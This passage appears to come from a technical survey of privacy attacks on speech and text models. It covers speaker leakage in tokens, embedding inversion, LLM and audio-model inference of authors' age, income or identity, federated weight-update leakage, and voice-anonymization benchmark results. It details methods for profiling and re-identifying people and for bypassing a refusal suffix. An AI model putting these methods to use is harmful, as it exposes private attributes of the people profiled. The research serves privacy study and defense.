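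Some systems appear to recover a voice from phonetic tokens because they supply the voice separately. Huang and colleagues reached a speaker similarity of 0.96 with clustered WavLM states, but their decoder also received an embedding of the speaker's voice. Van Niekerk, Letendre and colleagues (2026) make this division explicit in *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization*. They approximate the WavLM layer 6 states X of speaker k as a product:

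X_k ≈ C S_k

C represents the content, which is shared by all speakers, and S_k is a transformation specific to each speaker. Only C is converted into tokens, so the decoder needs a speaker embedding to restore the voice. The privacy of these tokens therefore depends partly on whether a service stores the speaker embedding with them.

Even tokens meant to carry only content can identify the speaker. Huang and colleagues trained speaker-recognition networks on the content tokens of four systems, including two versions of their own system, Kanade.

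| System | Speaker correctly identified | EER |
|---|---|---|
| FACodec | 76.8% | 8.9% |
| TiCodec | 56.2% | 13.4% |
| BiCodec | 0.5% | 38.7% |
| Kanade, 25 tokens a second | 0.3% | 36.2% |
| Kanade, 12.5 tokens a second | 0.2% | 44.1% |

The attacker could almost never name the speaker from Kanade's tokens, but could still link recordings better than chance, especially at the higher token rate. FACodec's leak was also audible when Huang and colleagues combined its content tokens with another person's voice information, as the rebuilt speech kept some of the original speaker's voice.

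### Which codebooks carry the speaker

Many audio codecs describe each slice of sound with several tokens, each from its own codebook. The first token gives a rough approximation, and each later one encodes part of the remaining error. A service could save space by storing only the first few tokens. In *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested what these tokens reveal. They rebuilt speech from the first codebook, the first two and so on in 17 codecs, then checked how many codebooks were needed for automatic classifiers to produce the same results as for the original audio.

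On average, reconstructing the speaker's sex took the fewest codebooks, followed by fluency. Emotion and accent took more, and age group and voice quality took the most. Among nonverbal sounds, laughter became recognizable after about 20% of the codebooks, but coughs and sneezes, which may hint at illness, took 50% to 60%. Discarding the later codebooks would therefore hide some traits but probably leave the speaker's sex exposed.

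Lee and colleagues measured traits rather than identity. They set their threshold at 90% of the agreement each codec reached with all its codebooks, so a trait could pass it with only a few codebooks even in a codec that preserves that trait badly overall.

Later codebooks can also contain most of the words. The codec Mimi has up to 32 codebooks, and its developers trained the first to capture content. But when Huang and colleagues combined the first codebook from one recording with the rest from another, the output lost almost all of the first recording's words and largely reproduced the second recording.

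### Pooling destroys words before voices

Storing fewer vectors makes it harder to rebuild a recording. Glytsos and McFee tested this on five-second clips of music with the vocals removed. They rebuilt each clip from a representation, then searched for the original among 26,367 clips. With EnCodec's 750 vectors per clip, the closest match was the original 89.4% of the time. With CLAP, a model trained to match audio with text, the rate was 2.4% for five vectors per clip and 0.6% for one.

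Even 0.6% is about 160 times the rate for random guessing, so a single vector still preserves something specific to the recording. But reconstructions from heavily compressed embeddings could have similar instruments but the wrong pitch or timing. The decoder was already trained to generate plausible music before it received any embeddings, so convincing audio doesn't by itself show that it recovered the original recording.

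*From Sound to Occupancy* (2026), a study of audio sensors in buildings, tested whether an attacker could recover speech from audio features. The attacker recovered 94.3% of the words from detailed features for each frame, almost as many as a speech recognizer recovered from the clean audio, but at most 1.0% from one vector per second. A classifier could still identify the speaker 76.8% of the time from the output of the encoder trained for the sensing task. The test favored the attacker, who had clean, close-microphone recordings and labeled speech from every candidate speaker. Even so, an audit that only tried to recover words would have missed most of the remaining risk.

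### Why a unique vector can be hard to invert

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still recovers the prompt when the stored states contain small errors, as long as the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states. In the example with three tokens, the closest candidates are 0.4 apart, so each stored state can be off by any amount less than 0.2.

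In a real model, mild rounding may stay within that limit in some layers but not in others. Rounding each of the 4,096 numbers in a Mistral-7B state to two decimal places moves the state by at most 0.32. In the collision tests, the closest pair of states in that model's last layer was 1.27 apart, so the error would be less than half that distance. The closest pair in the first layer was only 0.002 apart, so the same rounding could make some candidates indistinguishable. Those tests compared a sample of prompts, so other pairs could be even closer.

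*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes adding noise as a common defense for single embeddings, but neither Elaasar and Lopes nor Słowikowski and Majewski tested it. *Shadow Queries* also dismisses a proposal to multiply every vector by a secret number. An attacker can undo this by rescaling each vector to length 1. For example, if the secret number is 7, the vector (3, 4) becomes (21, 28), but both rescale to (0.6, 0.8).

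Injectivity guarantees that a prompt's last hidden state is unique, but it doesn't provide a practical way to recover the prompt. An attacker with only that state can't use SIPIT's shortcut of confirming the first token before moving on to the second. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work. Vec2text instead learns how changes in a text move its embedding, so its results are often only approximate. If an embedding is an average, more than one text may produce it.

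The length of the text probably also affects how much can be recovered. SIPIT processed prompts of up to 200 tokens because it had a state for each token, while Elaasar and Lopes tried to recover at most 80 characters from a vector. Their recovery rates are weak evidence about a database that stores a page of text in each embedding.

An attacker who already knows most of a text can recover the rest much more easily. Someone who suspects that a stored embedding represents "My mum drives me to dialysis on" followed by a day of the week can embed all seven versions and see which one matches. This requires access to the embedding model but no inversion algorithm.

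## Attribute inference from answers and from weight updates

An attacker can infer personal attributes without access to a hidden state, an embedding or a cache. Anyone who has a person's writing or a recording of their voice can ask a chatbot to guess the person's age or income. A company that trains a shared speech model on its users' devices can try to infer such attributes from how each user's speech changes the model's weights. In both cases, a correct guess may reflect only what is common in the population, so the results need baselines, as probes do.

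### Asking a model about an author

In a prompted attack, the attacker puts a person's text or recording x into a prompt P that asks for certain attributes. The model M returns a list of guesses, some of which may be refusals:

M(P(x)) = {(age, 40–45), (sex, female), (income, refused)}

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker's goal as making as many correct guesses as possible. This includes correct guesses the model would have made without reading the text.

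Inferring personal attributes from text became practical once general chatbots could do it without special training. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours labeling eight attributes by hand. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, with accuracy ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. In one example, it inferred that a writer lived in Melbourne from their complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic maneuver used there.

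The researchers inferred the labels from the same comments and labeled an attribute only where they found clues. The test used 1,066 labels out of a possible 4,160 (520 people times eight attributes). The 85.5% therefore applies to the quarter of cases in which a careful human reader could also reach an answer. If the researchers and GPT-4 shared a mistaken stereotype, a wrong guess based on it counted as correct.

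Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial anonymization tool that removed places, names, dates and ages. GPT-4 still identified location with 55% accuracy, down from about 86%, so much of the evidence lay in slang and context. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% for the attributes easiest for humans to label. For the hardest, it fell from 69.2% to 61.5%, but those percentages imply only 13 labels, so the drop is one label.

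Yan and colleagues found lower accuracies, 71.2% for GPT-4o and 68.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on artificial comments with assigned attributes. The data differ too much for this to show that newer models are worse at the task.

Recent models can often go further and name the author. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 one text at a time, without web access or a list of candidates. It named the writer of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference. None of the reviews had been public. It also gave the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. A correct name is much stronger evidence than a correct age band, because a default guess at a name would almost never be right.

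To name the author of a text, the model must also have learned that author's style from other writing. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, named the writers of 92% of stories by authors it had rated as well known to it, and of none of the 91 stories by authors it had rated as unknown. Someone who has published nothing is therefore fairly safe from being named this way, but their style may still be distinctive, and an attacker with samples of their writing could look for a match.

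### What audio models infer from a voice

Audio language models take in a recording directly, so an attacker can exploit the voice as well as the words. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such models on 22,064 clips. Most clips come from public lectures, and the labels come from the speakers' biographies. The prompt told each model to ignore the words and judge only the sound of the voice. A separate language model decided whether each answer matched the label, and refusals counted as wrong.

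The table gives accuracy in percent. The number of classes comes from the published examples. The chance level assumes equally common classes, since Wang and colleagues describe them as well balanced. The fifth column leaves out refusals.

| Attribute | Classes | Chance | Mean of nine open models | Mean when they answered | Best of all 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 50 | 92.9 | 93 | 96.4 |
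| Health | 2 | 50 | 42.9 | 48 | 49.6 |
| Income | 3 | 33 | 25.9 | 32 | 61.2 |
| Social stratum | 3 | 33 | 26.6 | 28 | 47.2 |
| Age | 4 | 25 | 30.5 | 31 | 50.3 |
| Education | 4 | 25 | 14.5 | 15 | 58.3 |
| Weight | 4 | 25 | 25.0 | 28 | 43.8 |
| Accent | 7 | 14 | 25.9 | 26 | 54.1 |

The 92.89% for gender that Wang and colleagues highlight is the mean of the nine models they class as open. The four closed models averaged 65.94%, partly because one of them often refused, and the mean of all 13 is 84.6%. Apart from gender, the open models clearly beat chance only on accent, and they did worse than chance on education and social stratum.

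The 61.19% for income comes from one model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, and another result casts doubt on comparing it with the 33% chance level. To find each model's default answers, Wang and colleagues gave it empty audio many times and recorded which category it named. They report that MERaLiON's pattern of answers hardly changed when it received real recordings, especially for attributes such as income, yet it had the second-best income score, 51.74%.

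That is hard to reconcile with three equally common income groups. If MERaLiON mostly gave the same answer, about half of the clips must have that label, and the baseline should be about 52%. Qwen3-Omni-Flash's advantage over the baseline would then shrink from 28 percentage points to nine. But its answers changed a good deal when it received real audio, so it probably used something in the recordings.

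The scoring may also be loose. The models answered in their own words, and the published examples of successful guesses include "50-60 years old" for both a "senior adult" and an "elderly" speaker.

Whether the voice or the words revealed the answer depends on the attribute. The health clips contain coughs, sighs, laughter and throat clearing but no words, and no model did better than chance on them. In the accent examples, the models' answers mention words such as "Stella" and "slabs", which come from a passage that speakers in accent research often read aloud. If everyone read the same passage, the words can't explain the accent results.

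The words are a more serious confound for education, income and social stratum, because a lecture can reveal a lot about the lecturer's career. When Wang and colleagues gave the models transcripts instead of audio, even the best accuracy fell below random guessing. They conclude that the models inferred these attributes from the voice alone.

Uninformative transcripts should produce chance-level accuracy. A score well below chance suggests that the models declined to answer or gave answers that matched none of the labels, so the transcript control doesn't show that the words were uninformative. In the published examples, models justified their guesses by citing vocabulary, sentence structure and a "formal, academic setting", despite the instruction to consider only the voice.

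Asking a model to reason step by step had mixed effects. Qwen3-Omni-Flash became more accurate on education, income and especially accent, while Kimi-Audio became less accurate on income and Qwen2.5-Omni on weight. The direction of these changes is more trustworthy than their size. Wang and colleagues report drops of 13.7% for Kimi-Audio and 23.5% for Qwen2.5-Omni, but the two models had scored only 1.98% and 19.13% on those attributes in the main test, so they could not have lost that many percentage points.

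For comparison, classifiers that Rahman and colleagues trained for the task reached 99% accuracy for gender, 75% for accent and 60% for profession when given several recordings of each celebrity. Their 83% accuracy for age is no better than always guessing the most common age band.

A determined attacker could probably learn more than a single prompt reveals. In *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a text model directed an audio model, asked it short follow-up questions and checked its reasoning. The pair beat audio models working alone by 9.8 to 40.7 percentage points. The test covered 12 attributes and allowed background sounds as clues. However, part of the data came from television dramas, where annotators labeled the characters. An actor's voice can't reveal a fictional character's income, so a correct guess shows that the model recognized a role.

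### Guesses that rest on no evidence

A model can also describe a person in detail when the input contains almost nothing about them. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave 18 models 212 everyday questions, such as "How do I improve my credit score?", and told them to infer five attributes of whoever had asked. Each attribute had two possible values. The researchers measured how often a model named one instead of answering that it couldn't tell:

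response rate = questions with a definite guess / all questions

GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. When models guessed, they mostly described the user as white, urban, well off and highly educated, and usually as male. One model inferred from a question about what to know before a cruise that the user was a wealthy white woman from a city. It based its guess about her sex on a supposed preference for planning ahead.

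Such guesses can still be right. If 80% of a service's users live in cities, a model that always answers "urban" is right 80% of the time, although its answer reveals nothing about any one user.

Panda and colleagues may be too strict in treating every guess as overreach. Topics carry some demographic information, as the conversations studied by Neplenbroek and colleagues show. The prompt also explicitly asked for an inference, so a high response rate partly measures how readily a model follows instructions. But weak clues from topics can't justify giving nearly the same answer about hundreds of different questions.

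An unsupported guess may also affect the user. In three models, the ordinary answer to a question was slightly closer in meaning to the answer for a user of the guessed gender than to the one for a user of the other gender.

Lee (2026) shows in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* that a confident guess can rest on a misleading clue. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand in a biology exam. The youngest wrote formally and cautiously, while the oldest joked about hockey tickets. Lee asked six models to match the answers to the writers' ages and sexes. Random guesses would be right a third of the time. In a separate test, the models estimated each writer's age without a list of options. The last column gives the share of estimates for the 17-year-old that were within three years of the true age or gave a range that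 included it. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct matches | Mean stated confidence | Correct free estimates for the 17-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94 | 67 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 87 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 64 | 17 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 86 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23 | 88 | 0 |

The three weakest models did no better than guessing and still reported confidence of 73% to 88%. They usually assigned the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman. For Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o, confidence was higher on average when the match was wrong. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69% when Lee mentioned that the answers came from a community college biology final, although this detail gave no clue to who had written which answer.

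Lee chose the texts because they defy stereotypes, so the error rates don't apply to writing in general. The successes are equally hard to generalize because every session used the same three texts. Claude's 94% is closer to one correct solution repeated many times than to dozens of separate successes.

A model's stated confidence can be informative in other tasks. Desai and colleagues found that when Claude Fable 5.2 named an author with at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time. But recognizing a familiar writer is a different problem from judging a stranger's age, so an attacker would need to check a model's confidence against known answers for each attribute.

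### What a refusal leaves in place

A model's refusal to infer an attribute is weak evidence that the information is missing. Wang and colleagues added a short instruction to HearSay's prompts, asking the models to respect privacy and avoid speculation. Across six models, the average refusal rate rose from 28% to almost 100% for income and from 5% to 58% for education, but stayed below 1% for gender. The recordings and the models' weights didn't change, so the instruction can't have removed any information from the voices.

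GPT-4o-Audio's results on gender show that low accuracy can be a misleading measure of what a model can infer. It refused 63.4% of the time and was right in 4.3% of all cases, or about 12% of those in which it didn't refuse. Guessing would be right about half the time, so many of the responses that the judging model didn't count as refusals were probably evasions.

Yan and colleagues searched for a string of tokens that, when added to the end of a text, makes a model refuse to profile the person who wrote it. With Llama-2-7B, this cut accuracy from 53.7% to 1.7%. The original text is still there in full, so an attacker could get around the defense by deleting the string.

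The same researchers also report a stricter score, which assumes that an attacker replaces each refusal with a random guess, so refusals alone can't push the score below the baseline. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the artificial comments fell to zero with the added string, but the stricter score was still 13.5%.

An attacker with stored embeddings does not need to query the chatbot to infer personal attributes. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, trained simple classifiers on embeddings of Reddit comments by users who had stated their own gender, country, age or personality type. On average, the classifiers' macro-F1 exceeded that of always guessing the most common group by about 0.25 for gender and for being from the United States, 0.24 for being under 25, and 0.20 to 0.23 for personality traits.

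These results are modest. With two equally common groups, always naming the same one gives a macro-F1 of 0.33, so a gain of 0.25 means a score of about 0.58, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. Agarwalla and Sayer also selected the most promising combinations of forum and attribute, and some comments stated the answer outright.

### What a user's speech does to a model's weights

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting recordings. Each user's device downloads the model, fine-tunes it on the user's speech and sends back only the new weights, which a central server combines. The server therefore sees how each person's speech changed the model. (Whether such weights count as personal data is a separate legal question.)

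Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, tested what a curious server could learn from a model fine-tuned on a single recording. The attacker first fine-tunes copies of the shared model on public recordings of people whose attributes are known. Each copy is far too large to compare directly, so the attacker keeps just four numbers for every block of weights: the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. For Whisper-small, this reduces 244 million weights to a list z of 1,916 numbers. The attacker averages the lists for each group, such as native and non-native speakers, and assigns a new user s to the group c with the smallest

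distance = ‖z_s − z̄_c‖ / (‖z_s‖ · ‖z̄_c‖)

where z̄_c is the group's average list. The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Attribute | Speakers | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 200 | 64 | 63 | 46 |
| Age (18–24 or 35–44) | 70 | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| Native or non-native accent | 200 | 100 | 80 | 93 |
| Dysarthria | 15 | 59 | 76 | 81 |
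| Calm or angry | 24 | 52 | 67 | 83 |
| Happy or sad | 24 | 50 | 54 | 75 |
| Calm or fearful | 24 | 46 | 48 | 73 |

The weight updates revealed age and accent almost completely, but predictions of gender from them were close to chance. In hidden states, by contrast, gender was the easiest attribute to predict.

One reason may be that weight updates depend on the model's mistakes. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, one step of training changes the matrix by

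ΔW = −η Σ δ_t x_tᵀ

Here x_t is the layer's input at frame t, δ_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that frame, and η is the step size. A hidden state can carry a speaker's gender whether or not the model transcribes that speaker well. But an update multiplies x_t by the error signal δ_t, so if the model already handles male and female voices equally well, their updates may look similar.

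Al-Ali and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which they tested for accent. Their attack had identified each of ten accents at least 90% of the time. After they trained the shared wav2vec 2.0 model on 137 recordings of other people with those accents, the attack's accuracy fell to 20% or less for every accent. The attack still worked on five accents that were not in this additional training. Because all the speakers read the same text, this suggests that the model's familiarity with an accent matters, not just its familiarity with the text.

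Familiarity can't explain everything. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of varied speech, far more than the other two models, yet it leaked accent at 93% and was the most vulnerable to inference of emotion and dysarthria. Familiarity also does little to explain the age results, since wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were trained on audiobooks read by adults, who presumably include both age groups.

The sample sizes and test design also limit what can be concluded from these results. The gender test held out 50 of its 200 speakers for testing, so 64% accuracy means 32 correct, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The age test left out everyone between 25 and 34 and used only male native speakers, which made the age groups easier to separate. The dysarthria test had just 15 speakers, and their recordings contained different words, so some of its accuracy may come from the words spoken.

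The near-perfect scores are also somewhat suspect. The attack separated Polish and Macedonian accents without error, using six training recordings of each and very crude summaries of the weights. A difference in recording conditions or in how the researchers processed the two groups could produce such results. Repeating the fine-tuning with speakers assigned to groups at random would help detect a processing artifact, but Al-Ali and colleagues report no such control.

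### Why an earlier attack found gender

An older experiment easily recovered gender from weight updates. In *Retrieving Speaker Information from Personalized Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition* (2021), Mdhaffar, Bonastre and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-layer speech recognizer separately for each of several hundred TED speakers. They then grouped the speakers into two clusters based on the weights of one layer at a time, without using gender labels. At layer 5, 96% of speakers belonged to the majority gender of their cluster (a purity of 0.96). The labeled speakers included 553 men and 212 women, so even clusters unrelated to gender would have had a purity of about 0.72.

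Gender was clear in the first five layers, while speaker identity was easiest to recover from the middle and upper layers. To recover identity, Mdhaffar and colleagues trained a network to turn one layer's weights into a speaker embedding, then tested it on people who were not in its training data. At layer 9, it could tell whether two personalized models came from the same person with an equal error rate of 9.07%.

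Two differences could explain why this attack inferred gender and the later one didn't. Mdhaffar and colleagues fine-tuned each model on five minutes of speech instead of one recording, which gives the errors more time to add up. They also compared a layer's full set of weights, while the later attack used only four summary numbers per block, which loses most of the pattern.

The older recognizer received an i-vector, an early kind of speaker embedding, along with the audio. An i-vector reflects the speaker's overall voice, including cues to gender. By the formula for ΔW, the updates to a layer that takes the i-vector as input contain that vector multiplied by the error signal. This could have made gender unusually easy to find in the early layers. Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper receive no such embedding.

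The attacker's method made a large difference even within the older experiment. When Mdhaffar and colleagues compared the weights directly, without the trained network, the equal error rate was about 48%, close to guessing. A company that ran only that test could have wrongly concluded that its users' weight updates were anonymous.

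## Voice anonymization benchmarks: design and results

Voice anonymization changes a recording before the user shares it, so that anything a service later computes from it should describe someone else's voice. The VoicePrivacy Challenge, which speech researchers have held every two years since 2020, tests how well this works. Its results also show which features of speech carry the speaker's identity, because the competing systems keep and discard different features.

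### The user and the attacker

The challenge treats anonymization as a game between a user and an attacker. The user wants a service to transcribe a recording and recognize the speaker's emotion without learning who is speaking. An anonymization system keeps the words but replaces the voice with that of a "pseudo-speaker". The attacker gets the anonymized recording and tries to match it to a known person, using several ordinary recordings of each candidate.

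The attacker also has a copy of the anonymization system, but doesn't know the random choices it made for each recording. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), who report the results of the 2024 edition, describe how this semi-informed attacker proceeds:

1. Anonymize about 364 hours of public audiobook recordings by 921 speakers.
2. Train a speaker-verification network on the output, so that it learns to use whatever traces of a voice the system leaves behind.
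3. Anonymize the candidates' recordings too, and average each candidate's embeddings.
4. Compare these averages with the embeddings of the users' anonymized recordings.

Retraining the attacker's network on anonymized speech makes a large difference. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing real-time anonymizer, Stream-Voice-Anon. Against a "lazy-informed" attacker, whose network had learned only from original speech, the equal error rate (EER) was 47.2%, close to the 50% of guessing. Against a semi-informed attacker, whose network had been retrained, it was 15.9%.

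Since 2024, systems have had to choose a new voice, called a pseudo-speaker, separately for every recording. If a system always gave the same person the same pseudo-speaker, an attacker could learn to recognize that voice, as *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026) explains. A system may also give all its users the same voice.

Destroying a recording is an easy way to protect privacy, so the challenge also measures what anonymization preserves. A speech recognizer transcribes the anonymized audio, and the word error rate (WER) is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If "My mum drives me to dialysis on Tuesdays" comes back as "My mom drives me to analysis on Tuesdays", two of the eight words are wrong and the WER is 25%. Added words can push it above 100%. In one experiment in *Listen to the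 Features*, Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues (2026) raised their system's EER from 12.0% to 19.5%, but its WER reached 105% and the speech was unintelligible.

For emotion, a classifier labels recordings as angry, happy, neutral or sad. It is scored by unweighted average recall (UAR), and random guessing would score 25%. The emotional recordings in the English test come from only ten actors, too few to test privacy, so the EER comes from audiobook readings. A good score on both measures therefore doesn't show that a system can hide the identity of an angry speaker.

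### Changes from 2020 to 2026

| Edition | Attacker | What had to survive besides the words | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ignorant, lazy-informed and semi-informed | Naturalness | One pseudo-speaker per person |
| 2022 | Semi-informed | Naturalness and intonation | Rankings at four minimum EERs, from 15% to 30% |
| 2024 | Semi-informed | Emotion | A separate choice of pseudo-speaker for each recording; minimum EERs from 10% to 40% |
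| 2026 | Semi-informed, with a stronger network | Emotion | Comparisons between men and women; a second track in four languages |

For each minimum EER, the organizers rank the qualifying systems twice, once by WER and once by UAR. EERs from different editions aren't directly comparable because the attackers and test conditions changed.

### Where identity slips through

Most systems split speech into several streams, replace the one that is supposed to hold the speaker's identity, and put everything back together. B1, the oldest design among the 2024 baselines, extracts three streams:

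- content features, which are 256 numbers per frame from a speech recognizer
- the pitch curve
- a speaker vector of 512 numbers

B1 then finds the 200 voices in a pool that are least like the original, picks 100 of them at random and averages their vectors. A synthesizer turns the content, the original pitch and the new vector into sound. In the 2024 test, B1 had an EER of 6.1%, compared with 4.6% for unprotected speech. Replacing the speaker vector achieved very little, because the content and pitch streams still carried the speaker's identity.

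**Content features.** Kim and colleagues probed the recognizer states that their system, LiveAnon, uses to represent content. A linear classifier picked the right speaker out of 40 for 28.8% of recordings, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Other systems use frames from WavLM, whose early layers identify speakers almost perfectly. Nearest-neighbor conversion, for example, replaces each WavLM frame with the average of the four most similar frames from another person's recordings. Three such systems had EERs between 6.9% and 9.4%. The search may preserve some of the original speaker's voice, because it can match frames by voice as well as by speech sound.

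Anonymization can still work with WavLM features. T9 (the challenge labels entries by team number) also uses them and reached 34.5%. It builds replacement frames by blending features from several speakers with random weights. B5 and B6 instead round the content features to a limited set of vectors, which removes some of the speaker information.

**Pitch and timing.** Several entries differ mainly in one component, so comparing them can show what effect that component has. The table gives 2024 test results in percent.

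| Change | EER | Emotion recall (UAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Take content from wav2vec 2.0 instead of a simple sound spectrum (B6 to B5) | 21.2 → 34.3 | 36.1 → 38.2 |
| Smooth the pitch curve (B5 to T12-5) | 34.3 → 42.8 | 38.2 → 37.6 |
| Predict pitch and durations instead of copying them (T38-2 to T38-1) | 15.2 → 28.5 | 37.0 → 32.2 |
| Add an emotion embedding (T38-5 to T38-6) | 31.4 → 32.8 | 36.4 → 40.8 |

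T38-2 copied the original pitch and durations, and its EER was only just over half that of T38-1, which predicted them. However, predicting them raised WER from 3.9% to 8.2%.

Another variant, T12-6, smooths the pitch and then adds random noise to it, yet its EER was 33.1%, almost ten points lower than T12-5's. The difference probably reflects how well the attacker's network trained on each system's output, because if the smoothing was otherwise the same, adding noise can't have given the attacker more information about the speaker.

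**The speaker vector.** The replacement vector can also reveal something about the original speaker. B1 picks voices unlike the original, so its choice depends on who is speaking, whereas a purely random choice doesn't. Even a well-chosen vector can't compensate for speaker information that leaks elsewhere. T12-1 replaced FACodec's speaker embedding with an average from speakers of the opposite sex and added noise, but still reached only 9.7%, which fits the earlier finding that FACodec's content tokens identify speakers.

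**Synthesis.** The synthesizer can't add information about the speaker, but it can learn in training to reproduce faint traces of the speaker in the content features. Schneider and colleagues use no speaker vector. They train their system so that wav2vec 2.0 produces nearly the same layer 9 states from the anonymized speech as from the original. Those states contain information about the voice as well as the words, so this objective also rewards preserving the voice. A narrow quantization step limits how much of the voice information gets through.

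### Results of the 2024 challenge

Thirteen teams submitted 36 systems. The table shows all six that reached an EER of 40% and some other informative ones. An asterisk marks a system that broke the rules, and all figures are percentages.

| System | Method | EER | WER | UAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unprotected speech | 4.6 | 1.9 | 71.1 |
| T8-2 | Nearest-neighbor conversion of WavLM frames | 6.9 | 3.1 | 56.7 |
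| T9 | Blended WavLM frames plus emotion features | 34.5 | 2.4 | 61.0 |
| T10-1* | Audio codec that separates voice, words and pitch | 36.9 | 2.6 | 64.5 |
| T10-2* | The same, with a more random new voice | 40.4 | 3.2 | 60.8 |
| T8-5 | Random mix of T8-1 and T8-2 | 41.3 | 3.2 | 47.1 |
| T25-1* | B5's type of content features plus a reference voice with a matching emotion | 42.1 | 4.4 | 49.0 |
| T12-5 | B5 with smoothed pitch | 42.8 | 4.4 | 37.6 |
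| T30-2 | Transcription and resynthesis with pitch and emotion features | 46.3 | 4.8 | 29.4 |
| T8-1 | Transcription and resynthesis | 49.5 | 3.8 | 30.6 |

T8-1 transcribes the recording with Whisper and synthesizes new speech from the text. This keeps only the words, and the attacker could do no better than guess. A speech recognizer could still transcribe the synthesized speech easily.

T10-2 appears to offer the best balance among the six most private systems, but its score is unreliable because its team did not anonymize the attacker's training data with the same randomization as the test data. According to Tomashenko and colleagues, this can weaken the attacker and make the system look more private than it is. The same problem affects T10-1.

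T25-1 broke the rules by using an emotion recognizer trained on the dataset that the challenge uses to test emotion. The team later substituted a permitted recognizer and scored slightly higher, with an EER of 42.8% and a UAR of 50.1%, so the violation made little difference. In one passage, Tomashenko and colleagues name T12-5 instead of T25-1 as a rule-breaker. However, they describe no violation by T12-5, and their statement that T8-5 preserved emotion best among compliant systems with an EER above 40% makes sense only if T25-1 broke the rules.

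Averages can hide large differences between women and men. The 4.6% for unprotected speech is the average of 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men. Among the submitted systems, T17 protected women better, at 34% compared with 20% for men, while T33-2 protected men better, at 37% compared with 24% for women.

### Why emotion suffers, and when it doesn't have to

Speech conveys emotion and identity through many of the same cues, such as pitch. T8-1 discards these cues along with the voice, which explains why the emotion classifier's recall fell from 71% to 30.6%, not far above chance. The classifier recognized almost no sad recordings as sad after anonymization by T8-1 or any of four other systems.

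Preserving emotion doesn't have to reduce privacy, because identifying one of four emotions takes at most two bits. A system can pass on the emotion label and discard the original pitch curve. T25-1 does something close to this by detecting the emotion and imitating a recording of another person expressing the same one. It did better than B5 on both privacy and emotion. T38-6 also preserved more emotion than T38-5 without losing privacy. But T30-2, which added pitch and emotion features to synthesized speech, did slightly worse than T8-1 on both measures.

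A speaker's habitual emotion can still help identify them, even if the anonymized voice is different each time. The challenge doesn't test this, because the attacker tries to match one anonymized recording at a time.

Three systems from the team behind T8-1 trade privacy against emotion by choosing a method at random for each recording. T8-5 apparently sends 40% of recordings through T8-1 and the rest through T8-2. (The published description has these shares the other way around, but the results of all three mixed systems fit only this reading.) Its emotion recall is about what one would expect from such a mixture:

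0.4 × 30.6% + 0.6 × 56.7% = 46.2%, compared with 47.1% measured

Its EER is much higher than one would expect. Suppose an attacker can tell which method produced a recording, which seems plausible because the two synthesizers differ. The attacker could guess on the recordings from T8-1 and use the successful attack on T8-2 for the others:

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 6.9% = 24.1%, compared with 41.3% measured

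This estimate suggests that much of T8-5's apparent privacy came from an attacker that trained poorly on mixed data. Stronger attackers in a follow-up competition sharply reduced the EERs of T8-5 and other leading systems.

### A stronger attacker in 2026

Miao and colleagues strengthened the attacker for the 2026 edition. Its network uses WavLM features and trains on about 9,000 hours of speech altered by voice-conversion programs before fine-tuning on the output of the system under test. The English track now also includes comparisons between men and women, since a system may have changed the speaker's sex. These pairs are easy to reject if traces of the original sex remain, so adding them could by itself lower the EER.

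Kim and colleagues measured LiveAnon's EER at 32.3% under the 2024 protocol and 18.0% under the 2026 protocol. The baselines' EERs also fell, as the table shows in percent. After teams submitted their entries, the organizers fixed an error in how the evaluation scaled speaker embeddings and updated the list of comparisons. Schneider and colleagues report the corrected figures, which are used for the final ranking.

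| English baseline | 2024 protocol | 2026, first version | 2026, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected speech | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| B2: shifts the voice's resonances | 4.5 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| B3: phonetic transcription with altered pitch | 27.3 | 16.9 | 14.2 |
| B4: audio codec tokens | 30.3 | 14.3 | 11.1 |
| B5: rounded content features | 34.3 | 21.3 | 17.1 |

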